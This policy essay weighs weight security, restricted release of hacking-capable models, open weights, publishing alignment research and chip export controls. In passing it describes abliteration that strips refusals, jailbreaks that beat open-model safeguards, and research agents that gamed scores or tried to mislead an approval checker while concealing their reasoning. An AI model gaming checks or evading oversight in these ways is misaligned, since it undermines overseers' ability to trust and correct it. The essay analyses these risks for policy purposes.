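A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SLs), based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out. The report covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
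|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Developers do not publicly state which of these levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic has said more than most. Its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so it is weaker than SL3 on that point, and the company has not promised to reach SL4 on its own.

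SL5 is further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to specify what an AI data centre would need to reach it. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. It also warns that AI will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. If so, defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang once it has an AI model that is good at hacking.

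### Why other measures depend on security

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless rival and pauses for three months to improve its safeguards. If its model weights stay secure, it still has a three-month lead when it resumes. But if the rival steals the weights on the first day, the rival can spend those three months using the model or building on it, so the pause holds back only the careful company.

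The risk of theft also grows with the length of the pause, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In an invented example with a 5% chance of theft each month, the chance of losing the weights during a three-month pause is 14%. Better security that cut the monthly chance to 1% would reduce the total to 3%. Theft also undermines restricted release, since checking customers achieves little if a foreign agency already has the model. Security is therefore worth more to a developer that plans to pause or restrict access, much as security made inspection worthwhile in the earlier example.

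Tighter security can increase the risk of concentrated power. Companies usually prevent leaks by letting fewer people see sensitive work, which also leaves fewer people able to object if the company's leaders misuse a model. Evaluators embedded in the company could reduce this problem, but they add to the risk of leaks.

### Early access for defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding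 Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, subject to conditions.

Access has since widened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations can apply to use the latest Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for biology. Business customers can also use it in a product that scans their code. The public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter classifiers. When the classifiers block a dangerous request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

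OpenAI, which likewise gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, makes organisations register before using its most capable hacking models, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also runs Daybreak, a programme in which defenders use its models to find and fix flaws.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, help explain the caution. One of its simulated attacks starts with the model already inside a company's network and requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's full attack simulations, after Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The simulated networks have no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are better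 evidence of what these models could do to a neglected network than to a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

GPT-5.5 went on sale in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on this test Anthropic's restriction gave defenders only a few weeks before a rival's customers had a comparable model. But OpenAI could still monitor and block those customers, and Mythos Preview was better at building exploits. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki puts it about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

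Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented case of what defenders did with early access. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and the developers' own improved methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. Epoch's researchers caution that spending on finding flaws surged at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the wider increase came from Mythos.

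In November, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery. Fixing the bugs one model finds does not make a program safe from the next model, so defenders need a new head start with each large jump in ability.

### How long the head start lasts

A restriction loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its longer network attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for AI in general and for hacking.

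| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

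The average gap in general ability since January 2026 was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Epoch AI). Both figures from AISI's July report describe GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

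These figures describe past releases, and AISI warns that they do not predict how soon an open model will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. It exploited flaws in a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. By that measure, Mythos Preview's head start lasted about five months.

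Anthropic ran that comparison, and it has a commercial interest in portraying an open Chinese competitor as dangerous. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview appeared. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at building exploits (The Decoder). Open models had therefore matched Mythos Preview on at least one important test by the end of the summer, but probably not overall.

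Defenders could also have had more time. Anthropic held Mythos back from February, but outside organisations did not get it until April. A developer can lengthen defenders' head start by sharing a model with them as soon as its own tests show the danger.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

At its April rate, Mozilla could fix about 1,700 bugs in four months, which would previously have taken nearly five years. But Mozilla has a professional security team, and Firefox updates itself on most computers.

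Anthropic reports that progress elsewhere now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI finds. A small team that learns of 200 serious flaws, the average for the first 50 Glasswing partners, and can deal with ten a week would need 20 weeks. If a comparable open model appears after four months, or about 17 weeks, attackers could use it to start looking for the 30 flaws that remain. If it appears after seven months, the team would have about ten weeks left to get users to install the fixes. A team that can deal with only five a week would need 40 weeks, so it would be late in both cases.

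Installing a fix matters because its publication shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without help, and eight that gave full control of the computer from 21 patches to the core of Windows (Anthropic). Open models can now do some of this too. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A hospital that takes months to update its machines may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

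In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had progressed so far that it hardly mattered whether companies withheld theirs. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren's claim goes too far for software like Firefox, where a few months made a large difference, but it is closer to the truth for organisations that cannot find or install fixes that quickly.

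In October, there was a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of the danger but thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working. The disclosures alone do not show whether defenders or attackers found the flaws first, or which models they used.

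A head start works for software because its makers can repair it, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus in four months. For biological weapons, a few months' delay helps mainly if someone uses it to strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. AISI's tests also did not cover biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller than the gap in hacking ability.

### The case for publishing weights

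People who favour open weights object to a small group deciding who may use AI. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse to serve a country, and a government can order it to do so. In June 2026 the White House made Anthropic take two models offline. An order like that could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Restricting access also requires everyone else to trust the company's judgement of itself, a concern similar to Buterin's moral objection to racing.

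AISI lists several practical benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work, and rely on a version that its maker can't change or retire. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, which is important for finding out whether it is deceiving its users. With a closed model, only the developer and the people it chooses can do this. AISI's research on making models easier to understand depends partly on open weights.

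Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

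Publishing a powerful model spreads power less widely than supporters of publication sometimes suggest. The largest open models need expensive chips, so most people would still rent access from a company. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match each leading model within a year or less. But if AI speeds up AI research, a company that stays even four months ahead could gain a permanent advantage over open models.

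### The case against

The main objection to publishing a model is that the developer cannot take it back. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month later, a company with a closed model can add a classifier or switch the model off. The publisher of an open model cannot do either to the copies other people hold. This makes publication especially vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer most optimistic about a release can go ahead even if every other developer thinks it is too dangerous.

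Users can also remove the safeguards that come with the weights. One technique, abliteration, compares a model's internal activity when it refuses requests and when it answers them, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 and found that the model kept most of its normal abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests, even without edits to the weights. The same tricks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. AISI, which does not sell AI models, likewise found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually asked again.

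Misuse is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. In a test by Anthropic, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. According to a post on the programmer's blog jyn.dev, attackers can now run cyberattacks in a loop. Attackers have started experimenting with open-source AI agents, which took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

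Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. He would still allow open models unless they have dangerous capabilities.

Z.ai took one precaution similar to Anthropic's, withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. This is weak evidence that Z.ai was reciprocating Anthropic's restraint, since it also had its own reputation to protect. Two weeks is also far too short for the kind of repair work that Mozilla did. Government review has not made up for the short delay, since the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones.

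### When each choice lowers total risk

Security has the easiest conditions to meet. It lowers total risk if the likely thieves are more dangerous than the developer and outsiders can still find out what the developer is doing. The first condition is plausible for today's leading companies, because the thieves would mostly be criminals and hostile states. It would fail for a company whose leaders meant to seize power.

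Restricted release works if defenders install fixes before attackers get a comparable model, and if the company widens access before its chosen customers gain a lasting advantage. Both conditions are easier to meet if the restriction is short and aimed at one danger. Project Glasswing mostly fits this description, though Anthropic alone decided who took part.

The effect of publishing a model depends heavily on what people can already download. The licensing example used invented risks of 6% for misuse and 5% for concentrated power. If publishing the first open model of a new strength raises the risk of misuse to 8%, the total risk falls only if the risk from concentrated power drops below 2.9%. If a similar open model already exists, the risk of misuse might rise only to 6.1%, and a drop to just under 4.9% would be enough. But a second similar model also does less to spread power, so it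 reduces the risk from concentrated power by less.

This makes it hard to justify publishing a model that is much better than other open models at hacking or biology. Publishing is much easier to justify when the model adds little to what attackers already have, or when the developer has waited until defenders are ready. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't take back a model it has already published.

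### Four-risk account

For security, "rivals follow" means that every other frontier developer, including those in China, protects its weights equally well.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because fewer careless groups obtain powerful models and models find it harder to copy themselves | Falls slightly, because only the company's own models are harder to steal or to escape with |
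| Misuse | Falls, because attackers cannot steal the strongest models | Falls slightly, until attackers can steal or download something similar |
| Concentration of power | Probably rises, because only the developers and their governments hold the strongest models | Changes little while others offer similar models |
| War between states | Not settled: a state that cannot steal a model may accept a slower pace or may attack data centres | Changes little, because a state can steal from a less secure developer |

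For restricted release, "rivals follow" means every other frontier developer also gives defenders several months of early access and publishes no comparable weights during that time.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls slightly, because fewer people run the strongest models without supervision | Changes little |
| Misuse | Falls, because defenders repair many flaws before attackers have the same tools | Falls slightly for software that users can update within a few months; changes little elsewhere |
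| Concentration of power | Rises, because a few companies choose who may use the strongest models | Rises slightly, because rivals' models soon limit the advantage |
| War between states | Not settled: networks become harder to attack, but favoured governments may gain new weapons | Not settled, because other states may see early access as preparation for an attack |

For publication, "rivals follow" means that every other frontier developer also publishes the weights of its strongest model.

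| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Probably rises, because nobody can recall a faulty model, although more researchers can study it | Rises if the model is well ahead of other open ones; otherwise changes little |
| Misuse | Rises, because attackers get the strongest models without working safeguards | Rises if the model is well ahead of other open ones; otherwise changes little |
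| Concentration of power | Probably falls, although those with the most chips keep an advantage | Falls slightly, because closed models remain ahead |
| War between states | Not settled: states become more equal, but all of them have stronger weapons | Changes little unless the model gives a weaker state an important new ability |

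## Alignment research that any developer can use

A developer can also publish its safety research while keeping its models private. If it publishes a method for making models less deceptive, for example, any rival can use that method without signing an agreement or trusting the developer. Publishing safety research therefore seems to be the safest unilateral step, because it could improve even a careless rival's models if that rival takes the lead.

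Suppose four evenly matched developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One of them finds a method that halves that risk. If it keeps the method secret, the total risk falls only to 8.75%, because the developer has only a one-in-four chance of winning. If it publishes the method and all four use it, the risk falls to 5%.

But rivals choose which methods to adopt, and they have a much stronger commercial reason to use one that makes models better at following instructions than one that turns away customers or needs extra computing power. Methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests have been public for years, yet the safeguards on leading open-weight models barely interfered with AISI's tests.

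### When a model obeys the wrong person

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that techniques for keeping AI under control can also make it more dangerous if people misuse it. They focus mainly on future AGI and count a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

Their argument starts from the danger of misalignment. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goals has a reason to take control from people. Alignment removes that reason, but the system then pursues the aims of whoever directs it. A small group with the only such system could use it to subjugate everyone else. Misuse on that scale requires alignment, because a long plan needs a system that reliably carries it out.

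Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse depends on the techniques developers use, not just on how alignment is defined. A system aligned with everyone's interests would exclude nobody. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's plans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two families of techniques. The first trains a model on feedback. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, replaces most of the human ratings with ratings from an AI model that follows written principles. The other family, representation engineering, finds the internal activity associated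 with a trait such as honesty and strengthens or weakens it.

All of these techniques work for bad aims as well as good ones. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A designer can train a model to serve a faction, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can do the same. Ordinary users have less control, but training that makes a model more helpful and honest also improves the answers they get to dangerous questions. Developers train models to refuse such questions, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.

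Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour what they call "worst-case AI safety", research that lowers the chance of an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's behaviour. Their main candidates are robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and AI control, which limits the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. They put even more weight on governance, such as outside risk assessments and legal liability, because it can reduce both misuse and takeover risk.

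Robustness protects whatever goals the designer chose, so it would also stop dissidents from subverting a dictator's AI. A model that firmly resists misuse may be harder to correct if its goals are wrong, while one that accepts correction from anyone in charge can be misused. These approaches reduce the trade-off between takeover risk and misuse but don't remove it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, since the reduction in takeover risk could be larger.

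Their claims about AGI are necessarily speculative, but governments and companies already use alignment methods to control what people can learn. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The paper also reports that the tone of Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company, changed quickly after Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with.

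Neither case is a catastrophe, and Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. The Chinese government can already censor chatbots well enough, so another paper on refusals would add little to its power. A method that made AI soldiers and officials completely loyal would add far more.

### The dispute over human feedback

Alignment research can also speed up the race by making models more useful. RLHF is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, many of them worried about safety, published an influential version in 2017. Five years later, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It then used RLHF to build ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field.

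Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped to start the race they feared. Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, replied in 2023 that it had made little difference to the pace of AI progress, because training on examples of good answers works almost as well. He added that without RLHF, people would have underestimated their models for longer and then made faster, more abrupt progress. The dispute is unresolved, since no one can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF.

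A safety method may be worth publishing even if it speeds up AI development. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but each month it brings dangerous systems forward adds 0.25 percentage points because there is less time to prepare. The method then lowers total risk if it brings those systems forward by less than eight months. These numbers are invented, and researchers have no good way to estimate them for a real method.

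### What safety tests measure

Researchers can more easily check whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

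| What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people like | 62% to 79% |
| Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Resists jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Does not flatter users by agreeing with them | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

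Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability, so a company can raise them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such gains as progress in safety.

The results show that stronger models get higher scores on some safety tests, but not that working on those scores makes models stronger, so they don't show that RLHF sped up the field. They are more useful for choosing what to work on. As companies build more capable models, those models will probably repeat fewer common misconceptions anyway. Flattery and dangerous knowledge get worse with capability, so outside research on those problems is more likely to make a difference.

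Later work has made the tests look less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. One tested whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Answering "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on a test of avoiding harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour. The harmful-task test measures how much of each task an agent completes, so a model can also score well because it is too weak to finish.

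*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 56 tests. Tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, but tests of refusal or bias often do not. A developer's model can therefore look safe on one test and unsafe on another with nearly the same name. The tests may still be well made, because refusal and bias may each cover several different traits.

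These problems affect any attempt to fund only research that does not add to capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured overlap with capability stays below a set limit. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between one safety measure and general knowledge was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. The fund could therefore accept or reject the same project depending on which models it tested.

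### Whether developers spend the gain on speed

A developer can also use a safety improvement to move faster or take bigger risks, as states sometimes did in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

Better safeguards have already let AI companies go ahead with training and releases they had been holding back. Stricter classifiers allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5.2 to the public, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it restarted its largest training run in August and before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

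Releasing a model with new safeguards is risk compensation only if the company would have waited without them. If competition would have forced the release anyway, the safeguards made it safer. Outsiders cannot see when the company would have released the model without the safeguards. Embedded evaluators could record a company's planned training and release dates before it adopts a new safety method, then check whether the dates change.

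When developers use a safety gain to move faster, they also make the next gain harder to achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

AI agents may be able to make up some of that lost time. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten common faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

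For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their results and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

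Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed, then combined the scores across tests using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scored 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. This rewards methods that improve results on every test. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

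For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the research team then carried it out.

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults covered | Ten | Seven |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for each fault | 30 ideas in total |
| Chance to revise after seeing results | Yes | No |
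| Pay or running cost | About $4 an hour for each agent | $150 an hour |

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault (Anthropic). These methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults with human entries, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help.

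Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People could not learn from a failed attempt, and picking the best of about 150 noisy scores favours the agents. The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly through known kinds of fixes, but much weaker evidence that they are better alignment researchers than people.

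In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of models may be able to help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was directly trying to improve scores on the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the final result, and the early model had already received some alignment training. Anthropic's full procedure also has to address far more than ten faults.

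Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. None of these became a reported result, but the check relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, so a model that hid its reasoning better would be harder to catch.

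### What cheap safety work changes

A full run of five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960 in model fees, plus the chips, which is less than the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues paid for eight hours of one person's work. Anthropic has published the software, so a careless developer can no longer say that fixing these faults is too expensive. The developer would need a capable model to run the agents. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, but their own models may soon be good enough.

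The same software could serve other aims. If a government replaced the safety tests with tests of loyalty to its leaders, the agents could search for training methods that made models more loyal. A company could likewise use programming tests to search for methods that made models more capable. Automated research therefore helps safety most when good safety tests are available and developers choose to use them.

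Good tests are hardest to make for the most worrying faults. Some of these faults may appear only when an agent works alone for days. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day run. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that if a model hides its misbehaviour, it can be hard to tell whether safety is improving at all.

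*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, describes a danger that remains even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research depends on judgement calls that are hard to check, and agents and people may miss the same systematic mistakes. A company can delay a model if it knows its research has failed, but it has no reason to if it wrongly believes the research has succeeded. Automated research could then raise the risk by producing convincing evidence that unsafe models are safe, faster than anyone can examine it.

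### Which kinds of research to publish

The likely effect of publishing depends on what the research lets people do.

| Kind of research | How it can lower risk | How it can raise risk | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring danger | Warns developers and governments before they release or rely on a model | Gives false reassurance, or helps developers plan stronger models | Lowers total risk in most cases |
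| Making models obey | Stops models from pursuing aims of their own | Gives the people in charge more power and makes models more useful to attackers | Depends on who controls the strongest models |
| Making models refuse | Makes misuse harder for ordinary users | Helps governments and companies censor information | Probably lowers total risk slightly |
| Understanding internals | Could reveal deception that ordinary tests miss | Helps people remove safeguards or build more capable models | Probably lowers total risk, with more uncertainty |

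Research on measuring danger has the best prospects because a careless rival can gain little power from a good warning. However, one respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) feared that work on predicting new abilities would help developers build them, so publishing the details of a forecast may be more dangerous than publishing the warning. Measurement also helps automated research, because AI agents can use a good test to find a possible fix within days. Test designers should keep some questions secret, or developers will train models to pass the test without becoming safer. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single test did not reliably improve its behaviour elsewhere.

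Research that makes models obey is the hardest to judge. It addresses loss of control most directly, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs, and rivals will adopt it quickly because customers want obedient models. A small improvement changes little if every strong model already follows instructions well. But if a method would suddenly make very powerful systems obey whoever controls them, its discoverer has good reason to share it with outside evaluators before publishing it. Research into models' internals poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, since knowing how to find a model's refusal mechanism also helps people disable it.

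### Four-risk account

The table covers a developer that publishes a broad range of alignment methods. "Rivals follow" means every other frontier developer, including those in China, adopts the methods and publishes its own. If rivals do not follow, they publish nothing and adopt only the methods that help their business.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Probably falls, because every leading developer can fix known faults; the gain shrinks if they use it to move faster | Probably falls slightly, because rivals adopt methods that make their models more reliable |
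| Misuse | Not settled: models refuse more dangerous requests, but those that attackers get past their safeguards are more useful | Probably rises slightly, because rivals improve obedience more than refusals |
| Concentration of power | Probably rises, because leaders with obedient AI need less cooperation from other people | Probably rises slightly, for the same reason |
| War between states | Not settled: military AI has fewer accidents, but governments may trust it with more weapons | Changes little, because published methods give no country a lasting advantage |

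## Chip export controls imposed by one country

Export controls limit what rivals can build, unlike published safety methods, which help only if rivals choose to use them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, both military and civilian. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe support the controls for another reason. They think a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

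### From fewer chips to a longer lead

Developers need AI chips to train and run models, because both tasks involve enormous numbers of parallel calculations. Governments can restrict the supply of these chips because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The United States also claims the right to control many foreign products made with American technology.

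Suppose that the computing power behind the best model quadruples every year. A rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power is then a year behind, and each halving of the rival's supply adds six months to the lead. Similarly, if the leader slowed down by giving up half of its own computing power, it would lose only six months of its lead. Real leads are shorter because the rival can also copy the leader's methods.

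Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from tighter controls.

### The rules in December 2026

A Chinese company that wants more computing power has several routes, and the United States treats each differently.

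| Route | American rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying the newest AI chips | Officials normally refuse a licence |
| Buying Nvidia's H200, an older chip | Officials consider each application, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Renting chips in another country | The data centre's supplier or operator needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |
| Getting chips through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers |
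| Making chips in China | Exporters need a licence for many advanced chipmaking tools; a bill in Congress would ban more of them |

Nvidia's H200 chip is two generations behind the company's newest chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

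BIS approved nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips, though Alibaba was allowed only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted (Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). BIS let Tencent buy 150,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, although Tencent was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military.

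Most of these chips never reached mainland China, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. In November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

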